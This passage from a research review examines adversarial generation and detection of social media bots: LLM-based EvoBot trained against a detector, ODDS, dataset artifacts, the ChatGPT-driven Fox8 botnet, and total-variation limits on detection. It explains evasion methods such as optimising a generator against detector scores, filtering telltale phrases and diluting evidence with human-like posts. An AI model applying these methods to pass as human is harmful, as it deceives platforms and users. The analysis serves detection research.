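The GAN was the easiest to detect. It produced the kind of vectors that RoBERTa, a language model, computes from tweets, but these did not decode into coherent language, so no bot could have posted the output.

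EvoBot was the hardest to detect, but it lowered the main detector's F1 score by only 0.062 compared with the original bots. That difference is not much larger than the standard deviations, which are about 0.04. The accounts kept their old profiles and connections, which limited how much the new text could help them evade detection.

These scores are hard to reconcile with the 0.851 at the start of the four rounds, which the same original detector scored against Llama 2 after fine-tuning on human tweets. The detector scored 0.497 against the untuned model, so fine-tuning on human writing would have made the model's tweets far easier to catch. Perhaps the researchers calculated the two sets of scores differently. The later scores are more consistent with each other. Against the final EvoBot, the original detector scored 0.393 and the final detector 0.550, so retraining appears to have recovered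 a good deal of the lost performance, even though the final detector had not trained on that version's tweets.

Kong and colleagues also asked five people to judge 300 tweets, of which 100 came from humans, 100 from EvoBot and 100 from untuned Llama 2. The judges correctly identified 38.0% of EvoBot's tweets and 72.7% of the human tweets, while the final detector correctly identified 35.3% and 87.0%. Given equal numbers of human and EvoBot tweets, the people would be about 55% accurate and the detector about 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

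### The theorem behind EvoBot

A proof in the paper shows that EvoBot would do best by behaving exactly as people do. Let x stand for an account's attributes and y for its activity. People with attributes x produce activity y with probability π_H(y | x), and EvoBot does so with probability π(y | x). As in a GAN, the best detector's output is 1/2 everywhere when the two match. (The proof replaces the term 1 − log F in the stated objective with log(1 − F), but the conclusion holds for both.)

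The theorem assumes that EvoBot's accounts have the same mix of attributes as human accounts. In symbols, q′(x) = q(x), where q describes the human accounts and q′ describes EvoBot's. The experiment did not meet this condition, because EvoBot wrote for bot accounts with bots' profiles and connections. Without the assumption, the best detector for equal numbers of each becomes

best F(x, y) = q(x) π_H(y | x) / (q(x) π_H(y | x) + q′(x) π(y | x))

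If EvoBot writes exactly like a person, π_H and π cancel, and the detector's output becomes q(x) / (q(x) + q′(x)), where q(x) and q′(x) are how common profile x is among humans and among bots. If the profile is three times as common among bots, the output is 1/4, so perfect writing alone would not hide the account.

The theorem's objective also differs from the one used in training. It penalises departures from human behaviour, which in itself encourages some imitation, whereas DPO penalises departures from the previous version of EvoBot. After the initial fine-tuning, only the detector's preferences keep EvoBot close to human writing, and obvious differences can remain.

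One such difference is tweet length, which averaged 94 characters for humans in the study and 176 for the final EvoBot. Kong and colleagues write that fine-tuning shortened the tweets dramatically, but by their own figures it lengthened them from 238 to 252 characters, and they became shorter only in the third round. The detector's score evidently does not require a tweet to make sense, since one sample from the final version is over 400 characters long and discusses diabetes risk "among women carrying obese infants".

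However, EvoBot shows little sign of mode collapse. The share of distinct word pairs in its output rose slightly, from 0.744 before the adversarial rounds to 0.763 after them. This measures variety more directly than the balanced losses that Shukla and colleagues relied on.

### A contest between a chatbot and a text detector

In *Adversarial Botometer*, Najari, Rafiei and colleagues (2024) set up a similar contest with smaller models. Their bot reads a message and writes a reply, having learned first from conversations involving bots and then from human ones. The detector, an LSTM, tries to tell the bot's replies from real ones. Its estimate of how likely a reply is to be real serves as the bot's reward, much as in SeqGAN.

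The bot's training loss fell faster than the detector's, and the researchers conclude from this that the bot learned faster. But the bot's loss reflects how well it chooses words, while the detector's reflects how well it separates two classes, so comparing them doesn't show that the bot was beating the detector. A better test would be the detector's accuracy on fresh replies at each stage, which the study does not report.

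The bot's reward rose during training, which can be read in more than one way. Najari and colleagues take this as a sign that the detector was improving, but by their definition, a higher reward means that the detector scored the bot's replies as more convincing. The detector's loss fell over the same period, so it may have improved on real replies while getting worse on generated ones.

In a second experiment, which the study calls data poisoning, the researchers added difficult examples to the bot class for political, financial and commercial bots from the Cresci-2017 dataset. The first examples were human posts that a detector was unlikely to flag, treated as if bots had copied them. The detector trained on commercial bots had the most trouble with these, and the one trained on political bots had the least. This may be due more to the amount of data than to the type of bot, because there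 were 3,810 political tweets, 932 financial ones and only 430 commercial ones.

The second set came from the trained chatbot. The detectors trained on political and financial bots rated these examples as close to human, while the one trained on commercial bots more often rated them as bots. Since a bot wrote the examples, the commercial detector seems to have done best, although Najari and colleagues describe its result as a failure.

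Detectors also transferred unevenly from one type of bot to another. One trained on commercial bots did poorly on political bots, while one trained on political bots did about as well on the other two types as on its own. Another passage in the study partly contradicts this account of the results. Four other text detectors had accuracies of 82–92% on Cresci-2017 and 80–83% on Midterm-2018, a collection of tweets about the 2018 US elections. Their AUC differed much more, at 0.90–0.97 on the first dataset and 0.52–0.70 on the second. Bots wrote 84% of the tweets in Midterm-2018, so labelling every tweet as a bot's would have matched or beaten all four detectors' accuracy.

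The study therefore gives little support to the claim that bots learn faster than detectors. It suggests that a detector's success against a generator depends on which bots the detector was trained on, and that retraining it on one type of bot may not help it detect the next.

### Who moves last

In a toy game, the winner can depend on which side moves last. Suppose a bot can write long or short posts, and a detector can flag only one of the two. The detector catches every bot if it chooses last and none if the bot does. If both respond at the same time to the other's previous choice, the catch rate can alternate between 100% and 0% forever, so the apparent winner depends on which round is tested.

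Real generators and detectors have far more options, but the last mover still has an advantage. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, gave that advantage to the detector. They instructed two language models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 235 billion, to imitate real users of Reddit and Telegram. Then they trained detectors on the messages and tested them on imitations of other users:

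| Detector | AUC, smaller generator | AUC, larger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on an older dataset | 0.812 | 0.596 |
| Trained on messages from both generators | 0.978 | 0.961 |

The larger generator was much more effective against the detector that had never seen its output. Giving the generators examples of how a user had written in similar conversations also made detection harder, but the retrained detector's AUC fell only from 0.986 to 0.953. The generators were not then adapted to the retrained detector, and Trokhymovych and colleagues expect that detectors will need continuous retraining as language models improve.

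The detector's gain was smaller in a study of fake news in which the generator and detector also improved together. Tian, Ho and Chen (2025) report in *A Symbolic Adversarial Learning Framework for Evolving Fake News Generation and Detection* that refining the detector improved its performance on the generator's refined articles by up to 7.7%.

### How often each side updates

EvoBot and its detector each updated once per round, so the experiment can't show what happens when one side updates more often. It does suggest that a generator may benefit more from an updated detector's scores than from additional scores from the old one. A version of EvoBot trained in one large round used as many preference pairs as the four-round version, but all of them came from the original detector's scores. It was about as easy to catch as the original bots, whereas the four-round version was somewhat harder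 to catch.

A generator can also get worse if it updates too often, as SeqGAN did when its discriminator did not keep up. This matters less to someone running a bot outside an experiment, who only needs to get past the current detector and does not have to imitate people perfectly.

### Access to scores and labels

EvoBot's training required 8,192 scores in each community (two sets of tweets for 1,024 accounts, four times over) and took about ten hours on eight graphics cards. Getting that many exact scores would be a bigger obstacle to repeating it than computing power, unless the platform published them.

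The detector had privileged access too. In every round it received a complete sample of EvoBot's latest tweets, all correctly labelled as bot-written, whereas a platform has to find new bots before it can learn from them.

La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, show how much detection depends on these labels. They used data from a five-day experiment on a research platform, where 80 bots ran four influence campaigns among human participants. The bots had learned by reinforcement learning to spread their message while avoiding a known detector. Detectors trained on older datasets were only 38.5–55.8% accurate on a test in which about half the accounts were bots. The low accuracy was probably due to the unfamiliar data as well as the bots' training.

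The researchers then retrained four detectors as the days went on, using three sources of labels:

- **True labels** improved every detector except one built on a Llama model. For a random forest that had first trained on Cresci-2017, the F1 score rose by as much as 31.1% relative to no retraining.
- **Reports from participants** often helped about as much, with a gain of up to 21.9% for the same random forest, but sometimes made a detector worse. Participants never reported 38 of the 80 bots, and only 47% of the accounts with a single report were bots.
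- **The detector's own confident predictions** required no outside labels but could reinforce its mistakes. One detector got worse when the researchers retrained it only on its most confident predictions.

La Gatta and colleagues did this retraining on recorded data, so the bots could not adapt to the new detectors. Even with that advantage, retraining improved a detector less reliably when its labels came from users' reports than when they were known to be correct.

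## Does training on synthetic bots help to catch real ones?

Retraining a detector works best with correctly labelled examples of the new bots, but on a real platform those arrive late. A generator could supply examples earlier, but they would help only if real bots later resembled them. Two attempts described above, the AC-GAN and the detector in *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework*, brought only modest improvements on other datasets. Two other studies report much larger gains on real bots, but one used web traffic instead of social media accounts, and the other tested its detectors on a single careless botnet (a group of bots under one operator).

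### Leaving one botnet out

Training on synthetic bots could improve detectors a lot, because they often miss bots of an unfamiliar kind. Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018), in *LOBO*, collected more than 1.5 million Twitter bots of about 20 kinds. In one experiment they took 500 bots from each of the larger classes and added an equal number of human users. The best of five standard classifiers was 93.9% accurate on this mixture. They then retrained the classifier without one class of bot and measured how many bots of that class it caught. Averaged over 13 classes, it caught 57.5%.

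The original classifier can have wrongly flagged at most about 12% of humans. If that rate stayed similar, catching an average of 57.5% of unfamiliar bots is far better than guessing. Echeverría and colleagues call a similar result in another experiment almost as bad as random, which is too harsh, because every account in this test is a bot and 50% therefore has no special meaning. But the detection rate varied widely between groups of bots. The classifier caught 98.1% of a botnet that had posted a few links and then gone silent, but only 0.7% of a group of spambots that mimicked ordinary users.

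The researchers also measured how quickly the classifier recovered when they put a few bots of the missing class back into the training data:

| Missing class | No examples | 16 examples | 32 examples | 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots that quote Star Wars novels | 59.4% | 98.8% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Spambots that mimic ordinary users | 0.8% | 86.8% | 94.9% | 98.3% |
| Traditional spambots | 1.7% | 25.7% | 49.4% | 81.6% |
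| Bots that contacted researchers' decoy accounts | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.7% | 84.3% |

The classifier missed almost all of one botnet, but found most of it after training on 16 examples from that botnet. A generator might therefore help a great deal by producing just a few synthetic bots in the right part of the feature space, but it would have to guess where that part is. For the bots in the last row, even 256 real examples barely helped.

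### What detectors learn from benchmark datasets

A detector can score well on a dataset by learning how researchers collected it. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) tested very small decision trees on the standard Twitter datasets. On Cresci-2017, one of the most widely used, checking whether an account has used the word "earthquake" separates humans from bots with 98% accuracy. The human accounts came from a project on detecting natural disasters through Twitter, so all of them had used the word. On TwiBot-20, checking only whether an account is verified gives 82% accuracy, five percentage points below the best published detector. The dataset's creators had automatically labelled verified accounts as human.

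Generators can learn the quirks of a dataset. A generator trained to write like the people in Cresci-2017 would learn to mention earthquakes, which would help it pass as human only in that dataset. GenBot based its model of human activity on the same 3,474 people. They had tweeted about earthquakes and may not behave like Twitter users in general.

Combining datasets does not solve the problem. Hays and colleagues trained a random forest on all but one of their datasets, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for ten datasets. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bots caught and the share of humans correctly labelled. Guessing gives 0.5. The random forest scored between 0.52 and 0.62 on seven of the ten datasets. It scored 0.77 to 0.84 on the other three, but those shared accounts or collection methods with the training data. The random forest used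 at most four simple counts, such as followers and tweets. In a related test on pairs of datasets, adding more features made little difference.

Detectors can transfer poorly even within one dataset. *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* (2025) divided MGTAB, which covers a single debate, into ten communities. Graph detectors trained on labelled accounts in one community did poorly in others.

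Qiao and colleagues used adversarial training against this problem without generating any bots. In their method, a discriminator predicts which of 13 datasets an account came from. Training adjusts the detector's internal description of the account so that the discriminator fails, which removes clues to the dataset, such as the earthquake tweets. This detector did best on the two later datasets mentioned at the start. Some of that performance may come from another part of the method, which uses a language model to summarise every account's posts in a standard format.

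### Filling the space around known bots

A generator can also add training examples where the known data have gaps. In *Throwing Darts in the Dark?* (2020), Jan, Hao and colleagues built ODDS, a system that does this for bots that visit websites. Radware, a security company, gave them records of 23 million requests to three sites. ODDS classifies sequences of 30 requests from one internet address, each described by 150 numbers, such as how common the requested page is and how long ago the previous request came. The data include nothing equivalent to a social account's followers or posts. The researchers set aside the bots that Radware's rules already caught, which left bots that had failed a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software.

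ODDS assumes that ordinary users' behaviour is more stable than that of bots and better represented in the data. Behaviour that ordinary users rarely show is therefore likely to belong to bots, including ones nobody has seen yet. A clustering algorithm first separates common behaviour from rare behaviour, and a GAN with two generators then covers each. Let p_b(v) be the density of ordinary users at point v of the feature space, and p_m(v) the density of known bots. The generator for rare behaviour aims for this distribution:

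O(v) = C where p_b(v) ≤ ε, and O(v) = 1 / (τ × p_b(v)) where p_b(v) > ε

C and τ are constants, and ε is the density of ordinary users above which a region counts as crowded. The generator spreads synthetic bots evenly over regions where ordinary users are rare, and produces fewer where ordinary users are more common. The generator for common behaviour follows the same rule in crowded regions. Elsewhere, its target distribution is 0.1 × p_b(v) + 0.9 × p_m(v), so most of its output stays close to known bots.

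The discriminator separates ordinary users from real and synthetic bots, and also serves as the detector. Unlike the GANs described earlier, ODDS is meant to generate bots that differ from the known ones.

Jan and colleagues trained on the first half of August 2018 and tested on the second. They compared ODDS with an LSTM that had no synthetic data and with OCAN, an earlier GAN that learns only from ordinary users. These are the F1 scores:

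| Site | LSTM, 1% of labels | OCAN, 1% | ODDS, 1% | LSTM, all labels | ODDS, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.904 | 0.901 | 0.900 | 0.915 | 0.918 |
| B | 0.446 | 0.707 | 0.784 | 0.883 | 0.902 |
| C | 0.697 | 0.450 | 0.734 | 0.759 | 0.815 |

On site B, with only 1% of the labels, ODDS raised recall from the LSTM's 0.355 to 0.845, recovering most of what the LSTM had lost from having so few labels. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of ODDS, because the LSTM's scores varied widely between samples of labels (a standard deviation of 0.305) and OCAN reached 0.707. On site A, the synthetic data made no difference. The bots there were about twice as far from ordinary users in feature space as on site B, so a few real examples were enough.

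Most of the gain on site B came from the synthetic examples themselves. Adding them to the LSTM's training data raised its F1 score from 0.446 to 0.719, about four-fifths of the way to ODDS's score. A simpler technique did just as well. The researchers made 300 slightly altered copies of known bots, chosen to fool a separate network, and adding these to the training data instead raised the score to 0.720.

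### What happened when the bots changed

The records also cover January and September 2019, so Jan and colleagues could check whether synthetic bots from August 2018 helped to catch later ones. On site A, ODDS still had an F1 score above 0.89 in January, but so did the LSTM, which was trained without synthetic data. The synthetic data therefore weren't what kept ODDS working. By September the bots had changed, and the F1 score of ODDS fell to 0.546. Labelling every sequence a bot would have scored about 0.71, because bots produced about 56% of that month's sequences.

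The researchers then retrained both detectors, adding the first 1% of September's data. ODDS recovered to 0.880, while the LSTM reached only 0.377. On this site, training on synthetic bots had not prepared ODDS for September's data, but synthesis made a small number of new labels far more useful. On site B, both detectors declined gradually over the year, and ODDS stayed ahead.

In an analysis of site B in August 2018, ODDS missed 298 of 1,986 bots, compared with 990 for the LSTM. For every bot ODDS missed, the 100 nearest neighbours in feature space were all ordinary users. A generator that fills empty regions can't help detect such bots, because the regions around them already contain many ordinary users.

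All 611 of ODDS's false alarms came from ordinary users who behaved unusually. In the region of rare behaviour, it flagged 44% of ordinary users' sequences. A website can handle this by showing the flagged visitors a CAPTCHA. A false alarm would be more serious on social media, where someone may lose their account.

Detectors of social bots already make errors of this kind. In *Why a bot is undetectable?*, Lopez-Joya, Diaz-Garcia and colleagues (2024) examined the mistakes of a random forest on TwiBot-20. It mislabelled 165 of 543 humans and 50 of 640 bots. One of the humans was a journalist and activist who used mentions and hashtags very often. One of the bots reported on sports events in plain text without links, so it lacked the usual signs of a bot, though it may not have been trying to hide. Other mislabelled accounts had only two or three tweets, too few for reliable averages. Treating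 unusual behaviour as suspicious, as ODDS does, would probably mislabel more people like the journalist as bots.

### Imitating individual users

Trokhymovych and colleagues generated messages, which are much closer to what social bots produce. For each real user of Reddit or Telegram, a language model used up to ten past conversations to write a short description of the person. The generator received this description and a more recent discussion the user had taken part in. In half the cases, it also received the five most similar discussions from the user's past. It had to write a reply where the user had replied, at about the same length. The researchers replaced long dashes and curly quotation marks with plain ones unless the user had used them before. They produced 263,594 pairs of real and generated messages in 17 languages.

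The pairing avoids the worst of the flaws that Hays and colleagues found. Both messages in a pair answer the same post in the same language, so a detector can't tell the groups apart by a topic, such as earthquakes, that only one of them discusses. A few accidental differences remained. For example, 4.2% of real messages contained links, compared with 0.6% of generated ones. A detector that treated links as a sign of a human author would misclassify many spam bots.

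The researchers trained three language models on these pairs and tested them on Fox8-23, a collection of real bots from 2023 (the Fox-2023 dataset in the tests by Qiao and colleagues). They compared them with detectors that had other training data or none:

| Detector | Synthetic training data | AUC per message | AUC per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| GECScore | None | 0.593 | 0.811 |
| OSM-Det | Polished, summarised and generated text | 0.620 | 0.861 |
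| XLM-RoBERTa | Mostly rephrased social media posts | 0.582 | 0.744 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Imitations of users | 0.714 | 0.972 |
| Gemma 3 | Imitations of users | 0.722 | 0.941 |
| mBERT | Imitations of users | 0.720 | 0.989 |

The two XLM-RoBERTa rows are the most informative because they show the same language model doing far better after training on imitations than on rephrased posts. The datasets also differ in other ways, so imitation may not explain the whole gap. The 0.989 score is the best of three on this test. A developer choosing a model in advance would probably have picked XLM-RoBERTa, which did best on the researchers' own messages and scored 0.972 on this test.

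In the researchers' own data, short messages were harder to detect than long ones. XLM-RoBERTa's AUC was 0.920 for messages of up to 50 characters and 0.990 for those over 150.

An AUC of 0.72 for single messages can become 0.989 for accounts because the researchers average the scores of all of an account's messages, which cancels out much of the random error. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread and the messages are independent, the AUC after averaging n messages is

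AUC(n) = Φ(√n × Φ⁻¹(AUC(1)))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With 20 messages and an AUC of 0.72 for each, this gives Φ(4.47 × 0.583) = Φ(2.61), or about 0.995. The measured value was lower, about 0.97, probably because messages from one account resemble each other, so each adds less information than an independent message would. A new account with only a few posts would be much harder to classify.

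### Why the Fox8 bots were an easy test

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found the Fox8-23 bots by searching Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. The search returned 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100 of these accounts, 76 probably belonged to people who were posting or sharing ChatGPT's output. But some of the likely bots kept linking to the same three suspicious websites, one of which was called fox8. Yang and Menczer collected every account in the search results that linked to any of the three, which gave them 1,140 bots.

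The operator had evidently connected ChatGPT to the accounts without filtering its output. Of the 1,205 tweets that revealed the accounts to be bots, 81% were refusals to write harmful content. About 12% were responses to requests that ChatGPT couldn't carry out, such as browsing Twitter.

These bots were easy to find, but older methods struggled to recognise them. Botometer's recall was close to zero, and Yang and Menczer write that even experts couldn't easily identify the bots one at a time. Trokhymovych and colleagues nevertheless warn that the dataset is an easy test of their detectors, because the bots' operator was careless and the text was generated at an early stage of the technology.

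All the bots also belong to one botnet. Echeverría and colleagues' classifier caught between 0.7% and 98.1% of the bots in an unfamiliar botnet, depending on the botnet, so success against one is weak evidence of success against another. The generators were language models from 2025, but the bots dated from 2023, so good results show that realistic imitations can teach a detector to recognise older bots, not that they can prepare it for future ones.

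The human accounts in Fox8-23 are also a problem, because Yang and Menczer took them from four older datasets, 285 from each, with tweets collected years before ChatGPT existed. A detector trained on part of Fox8-23 and tested on the rest can therefore learn to tell old tweets from recent ones, or general chatter from posts about cryptocurrency, the bots' main topic. This may have helped the detector in *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which was 98.46% accurate on the dataset. The detectors that learned from imitations could not have picked up these differences from Fox8-23, since they never trained on it.

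A detector that does well on a balanced dataset can do badly on random accounts, where bots are rare. Yang and Menczer scored accounts with a text classifier that OpenAI offered at the time, and with the best cutoff it reached an F1 score of 0.84 on Fox8-23. The same cutoff flagged 815 of 1,986 random Twitter accounts, or 41%. The researchers inspected the 250 accounts with the highest scores, and only a few looked suspicious. Some of the 250 had scored highly because of very short tweets such as "thank you". Trokhymovych and colleagues' detectors are much better at separating bots from humans in Fox8-23, but they have not had a similar test on random accounts.

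### The generators that real operators use

The bots researchers have since found differ in many ways from those the generators of 2019 to 2023 produced. Most of those generators were trained specifically to output feature vectors, sequences of actions or tweets. In the known cases, operators mostly used existing general-purpose tools, and only for part of the account.

Text is the clearest case. None of the bots described here wrote with a GAN. Yang and Menczer mention an earlier collection of 23 openly automated Twitter bots, which wrote with GPT-2, recurrent networks such as LSTMs, or Markov chains, which choose each word from the few before it. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) traced 3,389 bots that users had identified since 2005. Conversational bots became much more active in late 2020 and early 2021, and these were GPT-2 models trained on particular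 forums. Many talked to each other in forums created for the purpose. The study probably undercounts covert bots, since a bot had to attract at least ten votes from users to be included. The Fox8 operator used ChatGPT within months of its release.

People running fake accounts have used GANs, but to generate profile pictures. Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024) collected 1,420 such accounts on Twitter for *Characteristics and Prevalence of Fake Social Media Profiles with AI-generated Faces*. The faces were realistic, but their eyes were always at the same position in the image, which helped the researchers find the accounts. In a random sample of 254,275 active users, between 0.021% and 0.044% had a GAN-generated face, or about 10,000 accounts active each day. This is a lower bound because the method misses faces made by newer tools.

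The detector BotometerLite labelled 75% of the 1,420 accounts as likely bots, although people ran some of them. The accounts' behaviour was often crude. The largest group, of 1,066 accounts, averaged only ten followers and 15 tweets each, and its members all retweeted the same few accounts. The profile pictures were the generated part, and bot detectors usually ignore them.

The earlier generators got some things right. GenBot's accounts mixed tweets, replies and retweets, as did the Fox8 bots, whose activity averaged 26% original tweets, 36% replies and 38% retweets or quotes. The Fox8 bots also had a mild version of GenBot's flaw, since their habits clustered around this fairly even mix while people's habits varied much more. But GenBot was designed to hide the similarities within a group, whereas the Fox8 operator did not hide them. The Fox8 bots linked to the same websites and followed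 each other in suspiciously similar numbers.

Bot operators' tools may be easier to predict than their bots' behavior. Ferrara suggests updating generative agents regularly to follow the latest patterns in bots' content, but that requires finding the latest bots first. Trokhymovych and colleagues avoided that delay by starting from language models that anyone can download and guessing how an operator would use them.

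None of these cases shows an operator training a generator against a detector, as the researchers did. That is only weak evidence that nobody does it, because most of the known bots either declared themselves or made an obvious mistake. Yang and Menczer predicted in 2023 that operators would soon filter out the telltale phrases. In January 2024, researchers still found 67 accounts with GAN-generated faces by searching for the same kind of phrase, but that search could find only accounts whose operators hadn't filtered out such phrases.

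## Could an imitation become so good that no detector works?

In theory it could. If bots produced exactly the same data as people, in the same proportions, no detector could do better than guessing. The experiments described so far can't show that this has happened, because each tested particular detectors, and a bot that defeats one detector may be easy for another to catch. The performance of the best possible detector depends on how far apart the data from bots and from people are, which total variation distance (TV) measures.

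### The best possible accuracy

Suppose a detector sees one post from each account, and only knows what kind of post it is:

| Kind of post | Share of human posts | Share of bot posts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| Reply | 30% | 25% | −5 points |
| Retweet | 20% | 15% | −5 points |

TV is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

TV = ½ × Σ |p_bot(x) − p_human(x)|

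In this example, TV is ½ × (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.10. TV is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when bots and people never produce the same output.

The detector has to choose a set A of posts to label "bot". If P_bot(A) and P_human(A) are the shares of bots' and people's posts that fall in A, the detector's balanced accuracy is

½ × [P_bot(A) + 1 − P_human(A)] = ½ + ½ × [P_bot(A) − P_human(A)]

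The last bracket is largest when A contains exactly the kinds of post that are more common among bots. Both columns add up to 100%, so the positive differences must balance the negative ones, and the positive ones add up to TV. Therefore

best balanced accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2

In the example, the limit is 55%. The best detector labels every original post "bot", which catches 60% of bots and correctly labels 50% of humans. No algorithm can do better with the same information. But Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that the limit applies only to a particular observation. Giving the detector more information about each account can raise TV but never lower it.

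The distance that matters for detection is the one between bots and people, which isn't the distance that a GAN is trained to reduce.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a similar limit for AUC:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

They were studying AI-generated text, but the theorem holds for any two distributions. By the argument above, a detector's recall can exceed its false-positive rate (the share of humans it wrongly flags) by at most TV at any cutoff. AUC is also the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate. If recall exceeds the false-positive rate by exactly TV until recall reaches 1, that area is (1 − TV)²/2 + TV × (1 − TV) + TV, which simplifies to the bound.

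With TV = 0.1, the AUC can be at most 0.595. The best detector in the example reaches only 0.55, so the bound is not always attainable. A detector would reach 0.595 if a tenth of bots' posts were of a kind people never write, a tenth of people's posts were of a kind bots never write, and the rest were distributed identically.

Useful detection requires a much larger total variation distance (TV). Sadasivan and colleagues calculate that a detector can catch 90% of machine-written texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones only if the TV is at least 0.89.

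### Defeating one detector

The bound on accuracy also implies that if a detector has a balanced accuracy of b, TV is at least 2b − 1. But a low score sets no upper limit on TV, because another detector might do better. So even a reliable 48% for D* couldn't have shown that the generated records were indistinguishable from real ones.

Suppose a detector flags accounts that post more than 50 times a day, and an operator sets every bot to post exactly 49 times. The detector catches none of them. But almost no one posts exactly 49 times every day, so TV is close to 1, and a new detector could catch almost all the bots. The change that defeated the old detector made the bots less like people. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) models the same incentive for writers, who can, with some effort, change the one attribute that a detector measures.

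Sadasivan and colleagues' experiments include a case like this. They used a language model to rewrite machine-generated articles several times, and the AUC of one kind of detector fell from 0.965 to 0.252. An AUC that far below 0.5 is still informative, because reversing the detector's scores would give an AUC of 0.748. By their theorem, that requires a TV of at least 0.29.

*When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) found a similar gap with social media posts. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 2,000 tweets, then had it write tweets on 11 controversial topics. Four ready-made detectors were between 49.4% and 51.6% accurate on a balanced test. A detector trained on the model's own output reached 71.6%, so TV was at least 0.43 for a single tweet. Human judges were 53.9% accurate, which alone would have suggested a far smaller distance.

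A detector can use that distance only if it has suitable training data. One trained on tweets from the original GPT-4o was 50.5% accurate on tweets from the adapted version. Dawkins and colleagues conclude that detection isn't feasible if the operator keeps the exact model private, even when the detector's developer has closely related models. This seems too pessimistic for GPT-4o. In one comparison, a detector trained on tweets from another version, adapted with 800 tweets instead of 2,000, was 69.4% accurate, while one trained on tweets from the exact model was 71.9% accurate. But both versions had learned from the same collection of tweets, and a platform may not have such a similar model.

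### Do better models reduce the distance?

Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV shrinks as language models improve. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) makes the same assumption and concludes that detection will work only until model output comes close enough to human text.

Direct evidence that larger models imitate text more closely is limited. Sadasivan and colleagues first trained small neural networks on an artificial language, for which they could calculate the total variation distance (TV) exactly, and larger networks came closer to the original. They then compared four sizes of GPT-2 with the kind of web text it was trained on. Real text has too many possible sequences for a direct estimate, so they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared sequences of groups. The estimated TV fell as the models grew. But grouping tokens can hide differences and cannot create them, so the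 estimates are closer to a minimum for TV than to its actual value.

In both experiments, the models had also been trained to reproduce the text they were compared with, whereas chatbots have had further training for other purposes. Before Dawkins and colleagues adapted their models, a detector trained on each model's output was 99.9% accurate on GPT-4o and 99.0% on a Llama model with only a billion parameters. After the models were trained on 2,000 tweets, accuracy fell to 71.6% for GPT-4o and 83.8% for the Llama model. The more capable model's posts were therefore harder to detect only after the models had been trained to write like people on Twitter.

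### Adding up the evidence from many posts

Even if single posts are nearly indistinguishable, a detector can usually draw on many posts from the same account. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) uses this point to answer the impossibility argument, with a Twitter bot as its example. If posts are independent, any difference between bots and people adds up, and the TV distance between their collections of posts approaches 1 as the collections grow. The number of posts needed for a given AUC grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the distance between single posts, so halving that distance quadruples the number.

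Suppose a detector gives each post a score. The scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread for bots and people, but the average for bots is 0.2 standard deviations higher. If the detector averages the scores of n independent posts, the formula from the previous section becomes

AUC(n) = Φ(√n × 0.2 / √2)

This is 0.56 for one post, barely better than guessing, and 0.92 for 100 posts. Over the same range, TV rises from 0.08 to 0.68 and the best balanced accuracy rises from 54% to 84%.

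Chakraborty and colleagues tested the idea on news articles, Wikipedia paragraphs and machine-written continuations of them. In one test, giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUC from 0.73 to 0.97. The normal model predicts only about 0.81 from the added evidence, so pairing the texts must also have helped in some other way, perhaps by producing more training examples. Their tests with longer passages are more convincing. The AUC of ready-made detectors rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9 as the text got longer. It still rose with length after a language model had rewritten the text, though performance was about 15% lower.

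An operator can weaken the evidence by mixing in posts that are indistinguishable from human ones. According to a theorem in *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025), if half of a bot's output is human-like, the detector needs about four times as much text for the same guarantee.

### Posts that resemble each other

The calculation for 100 posts assumes that each post adds new information, but posts from one account usually share a topic, language and style. In Trokhymovych and colleagues' test on the Fox8-23 bots, 20 messages gave an AUC of about 0.97 instead of the 0.995 expected if the messages were independent.

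One way to explain the shortfall is a correlation r between the scores of any two posts from the same account, after allowing for whether the account is a bot. In that case, n posts are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. An AUC of 0.97 corresponds to about 10 independent messages instead of 20, which requires r to be about 0.05. This is a rough estimate, because the scores may not follow normal distributions and some bots may be easier to detect than others.

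A correlation of 0.05 sounds negligible, but it puts a limit on the evidence. However many posts the account has, they are never worth more than 1/r, or about 20, independent ones. For the Fox8-23 bots this hardly matters, since 20 such messages are enough for an AUC of 0.995. It matters much more when the imitation is good. Here is the AUC for the earlier difference of 0.2 standard deviations:

| Posts | Independent posts | Correlation of 0.05 |
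|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | over 0.999 | 0.73 |

With this correlation, the AUC cannot exceed 0.74, and collecting another thousand posts would make almost no difference. Improving the detector beyond that limit would require a different kind of evidence.

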